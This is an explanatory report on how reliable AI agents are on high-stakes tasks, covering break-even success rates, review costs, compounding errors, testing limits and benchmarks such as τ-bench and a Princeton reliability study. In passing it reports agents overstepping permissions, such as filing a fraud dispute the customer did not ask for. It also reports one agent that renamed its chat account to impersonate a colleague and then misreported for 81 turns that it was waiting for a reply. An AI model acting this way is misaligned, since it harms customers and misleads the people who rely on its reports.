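# How reliable AI agents are on high-stakes tasks

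## What counts as a consequential task, and what "reliable enough" means

AI agents are software systems in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as changing code, moving money or sending messages. Companies use them to write and test software, answer customers and process office paperwork. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent's error can take effect immediately, for example by sending money to the wrong account or deleting a table of customer records. Whether an agent is fit for a job therefore depends on how often it fails, how it fails, and how much harm a failure would do in that job.

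### What an AI agent is

In this report, an AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, finds no consensus on how to define an agent, though most definitions include some independent planning and action over several steps. *Building effective agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, gives a common short definition, describing agents as language models that use tools in a loop, with feedback from their surroundings. It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. The programmer Simon Willison prefers "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

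Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $40 lamp arrived broken. A program gives the model the message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, which now includes the purchase date and the refund policy. The model then outputs a request to refund $40. The program sends it to the payment system and adds the outcome to the model's input. Then the model writes a reply to the customer. The loop stops because the reply contains no tool request, which is one of the stopping rules in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*.

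The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A model by itself answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can request a tool, but other software has to run it. (Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reserves "harness" for the part that runs the loop. Many developers use the two words interchangeably, and "scaffold" here covers both.) The scaffold can also enforce limits, such as blocking any refund above $100 whatever the model outputs. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. So a bank that puts a well-tested model into its own scaffold has a new agent with an unknown success rate.

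### What makes a task consequential

A task is consequential, or high-stakes, when a failure does much more harm than a success does good, or when nobody can undo the failure. The stakes depend on how large the loss would be, whether someone can reverse the action, and whether anyone would notice the error in time to reverse it.

| Task | Size of the loss | Can someone undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? |
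|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding a purchase | Usually the price of the item | Often, with a correcting charge or credit | A customer who receives too little complains; one who receives too much may not |
| Changing a live database | From a few minutes' repair to a company's records | Only with a recent, working backup | A missing table shows at once; a wrong value in one column can sit there for months |
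| Renewing a prescription | Up to serious injury | The order, until the patient takes the drug; the injury, perhaps never | A pharmacist may catch it; otherwise the first sign may be a symptom |
| Making a bank transfer | Up to the whole sum | Seldom without the recipient's help, once the payment has settled | The intended payee will ask for the money, possibly after it has moved on |

Tasks with the same name can have different stakes. A mistaken $40 refund is trivial once, but not when repeated across 5,000 orders. An agent's own report also may not reveal a mistake. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked the flight, but confirming this requires checking the database for a reservation.

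Developers already sort work this way. OpenAI advises its customers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer. It also diagnoses failed connections between systems, but an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle security changes.

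### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy, or success rate, is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves. This distinction follows *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) that takes its four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering.

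Two of their examples show why average accuracy is not enough to choose between agents. In the first, two file-management agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by occasionally misnaming a folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other fails by permanently deleting documents from a shared drive. In the second example, two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same tasks, so its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, while the other might succeed or fail on any task on any day.

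Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Applying it requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions. None of these is clear-cut for agents. An agent may reach the right result by forbidden means, and it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed beforehand. For now the four behavioural dimensions are a workable substitute, but they do not yield a single guaranteed failure rate of the kind an engineer would put in a safety case.

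How much unreliability an organisation can tolerate also depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect (augmentation) or the output takes effect directly (automation). According to the Princeton group, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The same agent can be used in both ways, for example if the scaffold lets small refunds through and holds large ones for approval. If people only audit refunds after they are paid, the process still counts as automation because the money has already been sent.

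### The break-even success rate

Suppose that a success gains v and a failure loses L, both measured against leaving the task undone, with the agent's running cost already taken off. An agent that succeeds with probability p then earns, on average,

pv − (1 − p)L

per attempt. Unattended use pays only when this is above zero, and collecting the terms in p gives the condition

p > L/(L + v).

If a success gains v = $10 and a failure loses L = $10, the agent breaks even when it succeeds 50% of the time. If L rises to $10,000, the break-even rate is 10,000/10,010, or 99.9%, because one failure cancels the gains from a thousand successes. An agent that is right 99% of the time would then lose an average of about $90 per attempt.

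Doctors have used this rule for half a century. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975 for deciding on treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which equals L/(L + v) when L is the harm and v is the benefit. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. In consequential work for agents, the harm is much larger than the benefit, so the threshold is much higher.

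Engineers often count high success rates in nines: three nines is 99.9%, and five nines is 99.999%. When the loss from a failure (L) is much larger than the gain from a success (v), the tolerable failure rate is roughly v/L, so each tenfold increase in L requires one more nine. In *New Paper*, their summary of the Princeton work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that autonomous operation in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines before reliability stops being an issue. By the formula, that range fits tasks where L is about 1,000 to 100,000 times v. They also expect each nine to be about as hard to achieve as the one before.

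The deployer can lower L by making errors easier to notice and undo. Suppose staff catch nine errors in ten and repair each for $50, while the tenth still costs $10,000. The average loss per failure then falls to $1,045 and the break-even rate to 99.05%, so a good backup and a prompt alarm reduce the required reliability by roughly one nine.

### When human review pays

Let a review cost c per task, and let a share r of results still be wrong after it. Reviewed work earns (1 − r)v − rL − c. Comparing this with unattended use, review is the better choice when

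p < 1 − r − c/(L + v).

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for data that software reads from financial documents. But it measures loss as the difference between a correct result and a wrong one, so its loss already includes v.

In this example, review costs $5 a task and leaves one result in 5,000 wrong, and v is still $10. If a failure costs $10, review pays better than unattended use only when the agent is right less than about 75% of the time. If a failure costs $10,000, review pays better for any agent that is right less than about 99.93% of the time, and the reviewed work earns about $3 a task.

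Reviewed work can do better than unattended use and still lose money, so it also has to beat leaving the task undone. That requires r < (v − c)/(L + v), or about one remaining error in 2,000 in the $10,000 case. If the reviewer leaves one in 1,000, the same work loses about $5 a task. If a check costs as much as the finished task is worth, even a perfect reviewer can't make the work profitable. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, draws the practical line between extracting fields from documents, where checking costs far less than producing the work, and judgement-heavy work, where checking costs nearly as much as making the decision.

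The formula treats r as a constant, which is optimistic. Reviewers vary in skill, may overlook the same errors the agent does, and sometimes introduce errors of their own. There are also more errors for them to miss when an agent fails more often.

A firm does not have to review every case. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that 80% accuracy does not settle whether an agent is ready for use, because that depends on whether the firm can find the wrong 20% and at what cost. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a reviewer sees 30 of the 100 and gets 95% of those right. If the firm uses the agent's stated confidence to choose the 30 and they include 18 of the 20 errors, about 96 or 97 cases end up correct. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 30 are in effect a random sample, and only 84 or 85 cases end up correct, though the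 firm pays for the same amount of review.

Partial review can also make sense because unreviewed errors spread into later actions. In the simple model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if errors don't spread, a firm should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, the firm should review some, but not all, of its low-stakes actions. At the model's assumed rate of spread, 78% of actions can go unreviewed when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% can when it is 80% of the review cost.

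Firms may still skip reviews that these calculations justify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts they will, arguing that the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of having a person check the result.

### The human error rate as a second standard

The break-even formula compares using the agent with doing nothing. That is the wrong comparison for much consequential work, such as renewing a prescription or making a transfer, because someone has to do it. The obvious standard for such work is the error rate of the people who do it now, on the same cases.

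Suppose people succeed with probability h, and replacing them with an agent saves s per task. By the same algebra, switching is worthwhile when p > h − s/(L + v). If the saving is $5 and both the gain v and the loss L are $10, the agent's success rate can be up to 25 percentage points lower than people's before switching loses money. If a failure loses $10,000 instead, that margin falls to 0.05 percentage points, so the agent effectively has to match them.

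An agent can meet either of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose again that a task gains $10 if done right and loses $10,000 if done wrong, and that staff get 99.5% of cases right and an agent gets 99.8%. The agent makes fewer than half as many errors as the staff, but it falls short of the 99.9% break-even rate and loses about $10 a task. If the work is optional, the firm should stop doing it or find a way to make failures less expensive. If the work is compulsory, the agent is the better choice because it loses less than the staff would. Conversely, an agent that is right 90% of the time on a task that gains or loses $10 is well above the 50% break-even rate, but a customer used to staff who are right 99% of the time gets ten times as many errors.

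Comparing error rates also assumes that human and machine failures do equal harm. A clerk who misreads the refund policy gets only their own cases wrong, but an agent with the same misreading can apply it to every case in the company until somebody notices. The agent may therefore have a lower error rate but a larger L.

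## How small error rates add up, and how much testing proves a low one

A break-even rate such as 99.9% applies to a whole task, but an agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps to finish one. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, that no step's outcome affects another's, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability

(1 − e)^n.

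An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To complete the whole task 99.9% of the time, it can get only about one step in 100,000 wrong. As long as the number of steps times the error rate per step is small, that product roughly equals the task's failure rate, so the error rate per step in a 100-step task must be about 100 times lower than the failure rate allowed for the whole task.

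None of the three assumptions holds for real agents. Some wrong steps do no harm, agents correct some of the others, and one error makes the next more likely.

### Error recovery

If an agent notices and repairs a share q of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − q). With a 1% error rate per step and 90% of errors repaired, the effective rate is 0.1%, and success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would succeed equally often. Repair doesn't help when an error can't be undone, as with a bank transfer that has settled.

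How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on the kind of work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. In software engineering they recovered 72% of the time. They missed the mistake in their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message exposed it. In computer use they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because nothing in the environment confirmed whether a fix had worked. Much high-stakes office work is probably closer to computer use, since an error such as a payment to the wrong account produces no error message.

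These percentages don't estimate q, because the annotators counted only wrong decisions that took the task off any path to a solution, not small slips that an agent fixed at once. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested repair more directly. They took failed runs on long desktop tasks, restored the computer to its state at the decisive error or up to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%, the best results among six models. The states were hard because they came only from tasks the agent had already failed. From a clean start, GPT 5.5 completed 85% of tasks. No model recovered when it resumed 25 steps after the error, at which point the 20 most recent screenshots it could see no longer included the error. Recovery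 rose by as much as 20 percentage points when the agent was told where the error was, so a large part of the difficulty was finding it.

The information needed to correct an error is often already in the run's record. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents use such evidence to recover. One agent in the paper had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

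Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, but 40.4% were wrong after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software figures held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. The average run in their software sample had 28 steps. At that error rate, 25% of 28-step runs would be free of errors if errors were independent, compared with 43% if they clustered. Using the average step error rate in the simple formula therefore underestimates how many runs are free of errors, while the runs that do have errors tend to have more of them than the formula predicts.

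The clustering may arise partly because a model's earlier mistakes stay in its input and influence what it produces next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. It estimates from a manual reading of failures that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of those on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). It acknowledges that judging which steps were correct in these tasks is subjective.

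### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count, since one agent may do in ten what another does in fifty. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. Success then declines exponentially with task length t:

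success rate = 2^(−t/T).

T is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to do it more reliably. An agent should achieve a success rate p on tasks whose length is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. That is about a third of the half-life at 80%, a seventieth at 99% and a seven-hundredth at 99.9%. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

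Ord's evidence was suggestive. The exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord compared them without a formal statistical test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The exponential curve predicts a third, which Ord considered a reasonable match given the noise in the data. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. The gap could come from better recovery from mistakes or from averaging over people of different ability.

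In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), in which s sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of failure changes as time passes. A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a k below 1 means that the risk falls the longer the agent has worked. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every agent, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves give these limits:

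| Success rate | Longest task if k = 1 (half-life model) | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | Under a tenth of a second |

No one can do an office task in a tenth of a second, so the bottom row mainly shows that the curves extend beyond the data. Ord makes a similar point about METR's own curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data aren't sufficient to tell which is right. Many consequential tasks also require reliability well above 99%.

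The falling risk may also be an illusion created by mixing easier and harder tasks. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and three hours on the other half, with constant risk within each task. It would complete 71% of 20-minute tasks and 40% of 80-minute tasks, but a single half-life fitted to the 71% would predict only 26% for the 80-minute tasks. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, so the overall curve flattens. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this general shape can't show whether the risk falls within a task. Repeated runs of the same METR tasks gave no sign that it does, assuming that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

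That proviso can fail. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a chain of 24 arithmetic steps, both on its own and as the first half of a 48-step task. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b fell by 32 percentage points when a 48-step chain became the first half of a 96-step one. These were arithmetic exercises for small models, but they are evidence against predicting success on long tasks by measuring the success rate per step on short ones and raising it to a power.

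### A million steps without an error

A developer can keep steps from getting harder as a task gets longer by showing the model only one step at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed with more.

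The researchers made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and a program passed both to the next call. For each move, the program collected at least three answers and accepted one only when it had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them.

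If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes against a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a single answer is right 99.9% of the time (p) and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win (k), the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%, whereas without voting an error would be almost certain. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long tasks. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

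This worked because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and tested only its execution. In most real work, the hardest part is deciding what the steps are. Each move also had one correct answer, which a program could compare character by character, and the position of the disks contained all the information required for the next call. With an insurance claim, the number of steps depends on what the file contains, two sound assessments may use different words, and an early detail may matter much later.

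Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. If the model prefers a wrong answer at one step, more votes make that answer more likely to win. The puzzle came closer to this than its average error rate suggests, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (short pieces of text) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers counted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding such answers removed some of these double errors. In office work, a shared error may instead come from the input, such as a misleading date on a claim form that every copy of the model reads. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same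 model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave a wrong estimate of how often they would all fail.

### How many clean runs prove a low failure rate

In the puzzle, a program could check every move against a known solution. A company usually has to run its agent and grade the results to learn whether the agent fails once in 100 tasks or once in 1,000.

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. We can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

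| Success rate to prove | Clean runs needed | Grading time at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so proving 99.9% then takes about 4,700 runs. An agent that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 tasks to have a 90% chance.

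The rule also requires that the runs be sampled independently from the work the agent will do. Running ten tasks 300 times each gives 3,000 runs but only ten tasks. If the agent always failed on one kind of task that made up a tenth of the real work, a random choice of ten tasks would miss that kind 35% of the time, and all 3,000 runs could still succeed. With no failures on ten tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks the agent always fails is about 26%, however often the company repeats them. Repetition does measure consistency, including pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

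Agents tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which 83% of the sets were either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been. Repeating a task the agent has already completed is therefore less informative than testing it on a new one.

Changing the model restarts the count, because the old runs tested a different system. The new version may be better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled. Pan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes in prompts, tools, policies and workflows, and advise developers to document each change and retest whatever it affects. A firm that can grade 300 runs a week needs ten weeks to prove 99.9% reliability, so it can't finish if its supplier replaces the model every two months. Proving 99.999% would take the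 firm 19 years, with no changes to the agent in that time.

### Butler and Finelli's argument, and the replies

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Flight-control software may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated that a single copy of a system this reliable would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years to see one fail.

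Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long. When Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six earlier programs, they found that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.3 years. By the same formula, an agent with the same input rate that takes five minutes per test would need about 4,000 years on one machine.

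Running several versions and taking a vote can reduce errors, but how much depends on whether the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Independence is hard to establish by testing, however. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would imply. A 100-year test would probably never catch them failing together, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

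For most office work, the argument doesn't rule out proof by testing. Proving three nines takes a few thousand runs without a failure, which is feasible for refunds, and a company could conceivably prove five nines if it handles hundreds of thousands of similar cases that a program can grade. The argument applies fully to an agent that could kill someone, and in practice to any rare and varied task for which nobody can collect enough cases. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Safety engineers still test software, and according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

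One response is to deploy the agent in stages. A company starts with cases where a failure would do little harm, counts successes and failures, and extends the agent's authority as the record grows. Real use supplies both the number of runs and the right mix of tasks. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day would need 300 days without a failure to support a claim of 99.999% reliability. But the company may not notice every failure. If it notices only half of them, n runs with no known failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, so agent failures are easy to miss. Success on 300,000 small refunds would also be weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large transfer.

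A second response to this problem is to have a person, a program or a different model independently check the output before it takes effect. The check can catch only errors that the checker doesn't also make, and its independence is as hard to prove as that of Butler and Finelli's three versions. A program that compares the payee's account number with the one on file is more likely to be independent than another copy of the same model, because it works differently.

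Engineers can also rely on a system's design, not only on tests of its behavior. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue for mathematically proving that a system meets its specification, and for keeping designs simple enough to make such proofs practical. Nobody can yet specify a good refund decision precisely enough to prove that a language model will always make one. But the scaffold is ordinary software, so engineers can verify that it always enforces a rule such as the $100 refund limit. This limit caps the cost of one wrong refund, even though the model's error rate remains unknown. A second limit, on the total refunded each day, caps the daily cost if the model repeats the same error across thousands of orders.

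## Tests that repeat the same task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most agent benchmarks report a single average success rate, which can't show whether an agent that issued the right refund today would do so again tomorrow. Some researchers therefore run each task several times, and a few also change the conditions between runs by rewording the request or making a tool fail.

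### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. pass@k suits programming problems, because automatic tests can pick the working program out of several attempts. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt affects somebody.

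Suppose two agents each succeed 50% of the time. The first always solves the same half of its tasks and never the rest, so its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 50%. The second has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.5^8, or 0.4%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%. A developer with a good set of automatic tests should prefer the second agent, since it will almost certainly produce a working program within eight attempts. A shop issuing refunds should prefer the first, because each attempt moves money and the first agent's failures are predictable.

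To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Simply squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

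Comparing pass^k with the average success rate also shows whether an agent's failures are concentrated on certain tasks. If the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^k equals the average raised to the power k. The more its failures fall on the same tasks, the closer pass^k is to the average.

### τ-bench and its successors

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in 2024 with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent has the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its database. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know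 both amounts. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

Each run of a task starts from the same script and database, so runs differ only because the two models word their messages differently. The final check is fast and objective but incomplete. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by returning the right item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

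GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. Some of its airline failures were probably caused by errors in the benchmark. A later audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, which can cause correct work to be marked as a failure on every try.

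Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the older tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected those tasks and added harder ones. In its banking tasks, the agent has to find the right procedures among 698 internal documents. The average task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. At launch, GPT-5.2 scored highest, with an average of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached an average of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%, so consistency improved proportionally more than the average.

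At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest average score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the tasks itself, so its scores may not be directly comparable with Sierra's. It gives only averages, so its results don't show whether agents have also become more consistent since May.

Even when Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best average was only about 40%. Many models also carried out the right actions and then added others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Sierra found that voice agents completed 26–38% of their tasks on phone calls with accents, background noise and poor connections, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. A single misheard letter in a confirmation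 code could stop the agent from verifying the caller, and every later step then failed too.

### The twelve Princeton metrics

pass^k covers only one part of reliability, which is getting the same result from the same request. Rabanser and colleagues, whose four dimensions of reliability appeared earlier, measure them with twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

For outcome consistency, they take the share p of successful runs on each task, calculate

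(2p − 1)²,

and average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. Three out of five gives 0.04, and five out of five gives 1. Zero out of five also gives 1, because the metric deliberately ignores whether the agent is any good. The formula in the first version of the study contained an error that gave a score of zero to every task without five identical outcomes. Four readers pointed this out, and the team corrected it, so the consistency scores of 30–75% in early accounts of the study are out of date.

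Predictability depends on the agent's own confidence. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how likely it is to have succeeded. To measure calibration, they group the answers by stated confidence and calculate

1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |y_b − c_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the N answers, c_b is the average confidence in the group and y_b is the actual success rate. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task but succeeds on 55% scores 0.65.

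Discrimination is measured by pairing every success with every failure and taking the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing gives 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. A firm that wants to send only the doubtful cases to a reviewer therefore needs good discrimination. A third metric, the Brier score, penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

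Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does. A language model reads the record of each run, looks for violations and rates the worst one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) in severity. The safety score is then

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability figure, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. The safety score can also be falsely reassuring. One agent in the study broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks and still scored 0.97.

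The three robustness metrics are simpler. Each divides the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

### What the Princeton study found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the audit. The researchers ran every task five times. Where a model had a setting for randomness, they set it to zero, but small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic can still change the output. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats.

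Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| Metric | What a score of 1 means | Least accurate agent (16.7%) | Most accurate agent (80.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Each task always succeeds or always fails | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Action types | The agent uses the same mix of actions every time | 0.77 | 0.79 |
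| Action order | It takes the same actions in the same order | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Resource use | Time and cost don't vary between runs | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Tool faults | Failing tools don't reduce accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | New field names and formats don't reduce accuracy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Rewording | Rewording the request doesn't reduce accuracy | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 |
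| Discrimination | Every success gets more confidence than any failure | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | The agent is certain and right about every outcome | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | The agent breaks no rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | Violations do no harm | 0.40 | 0.88 |

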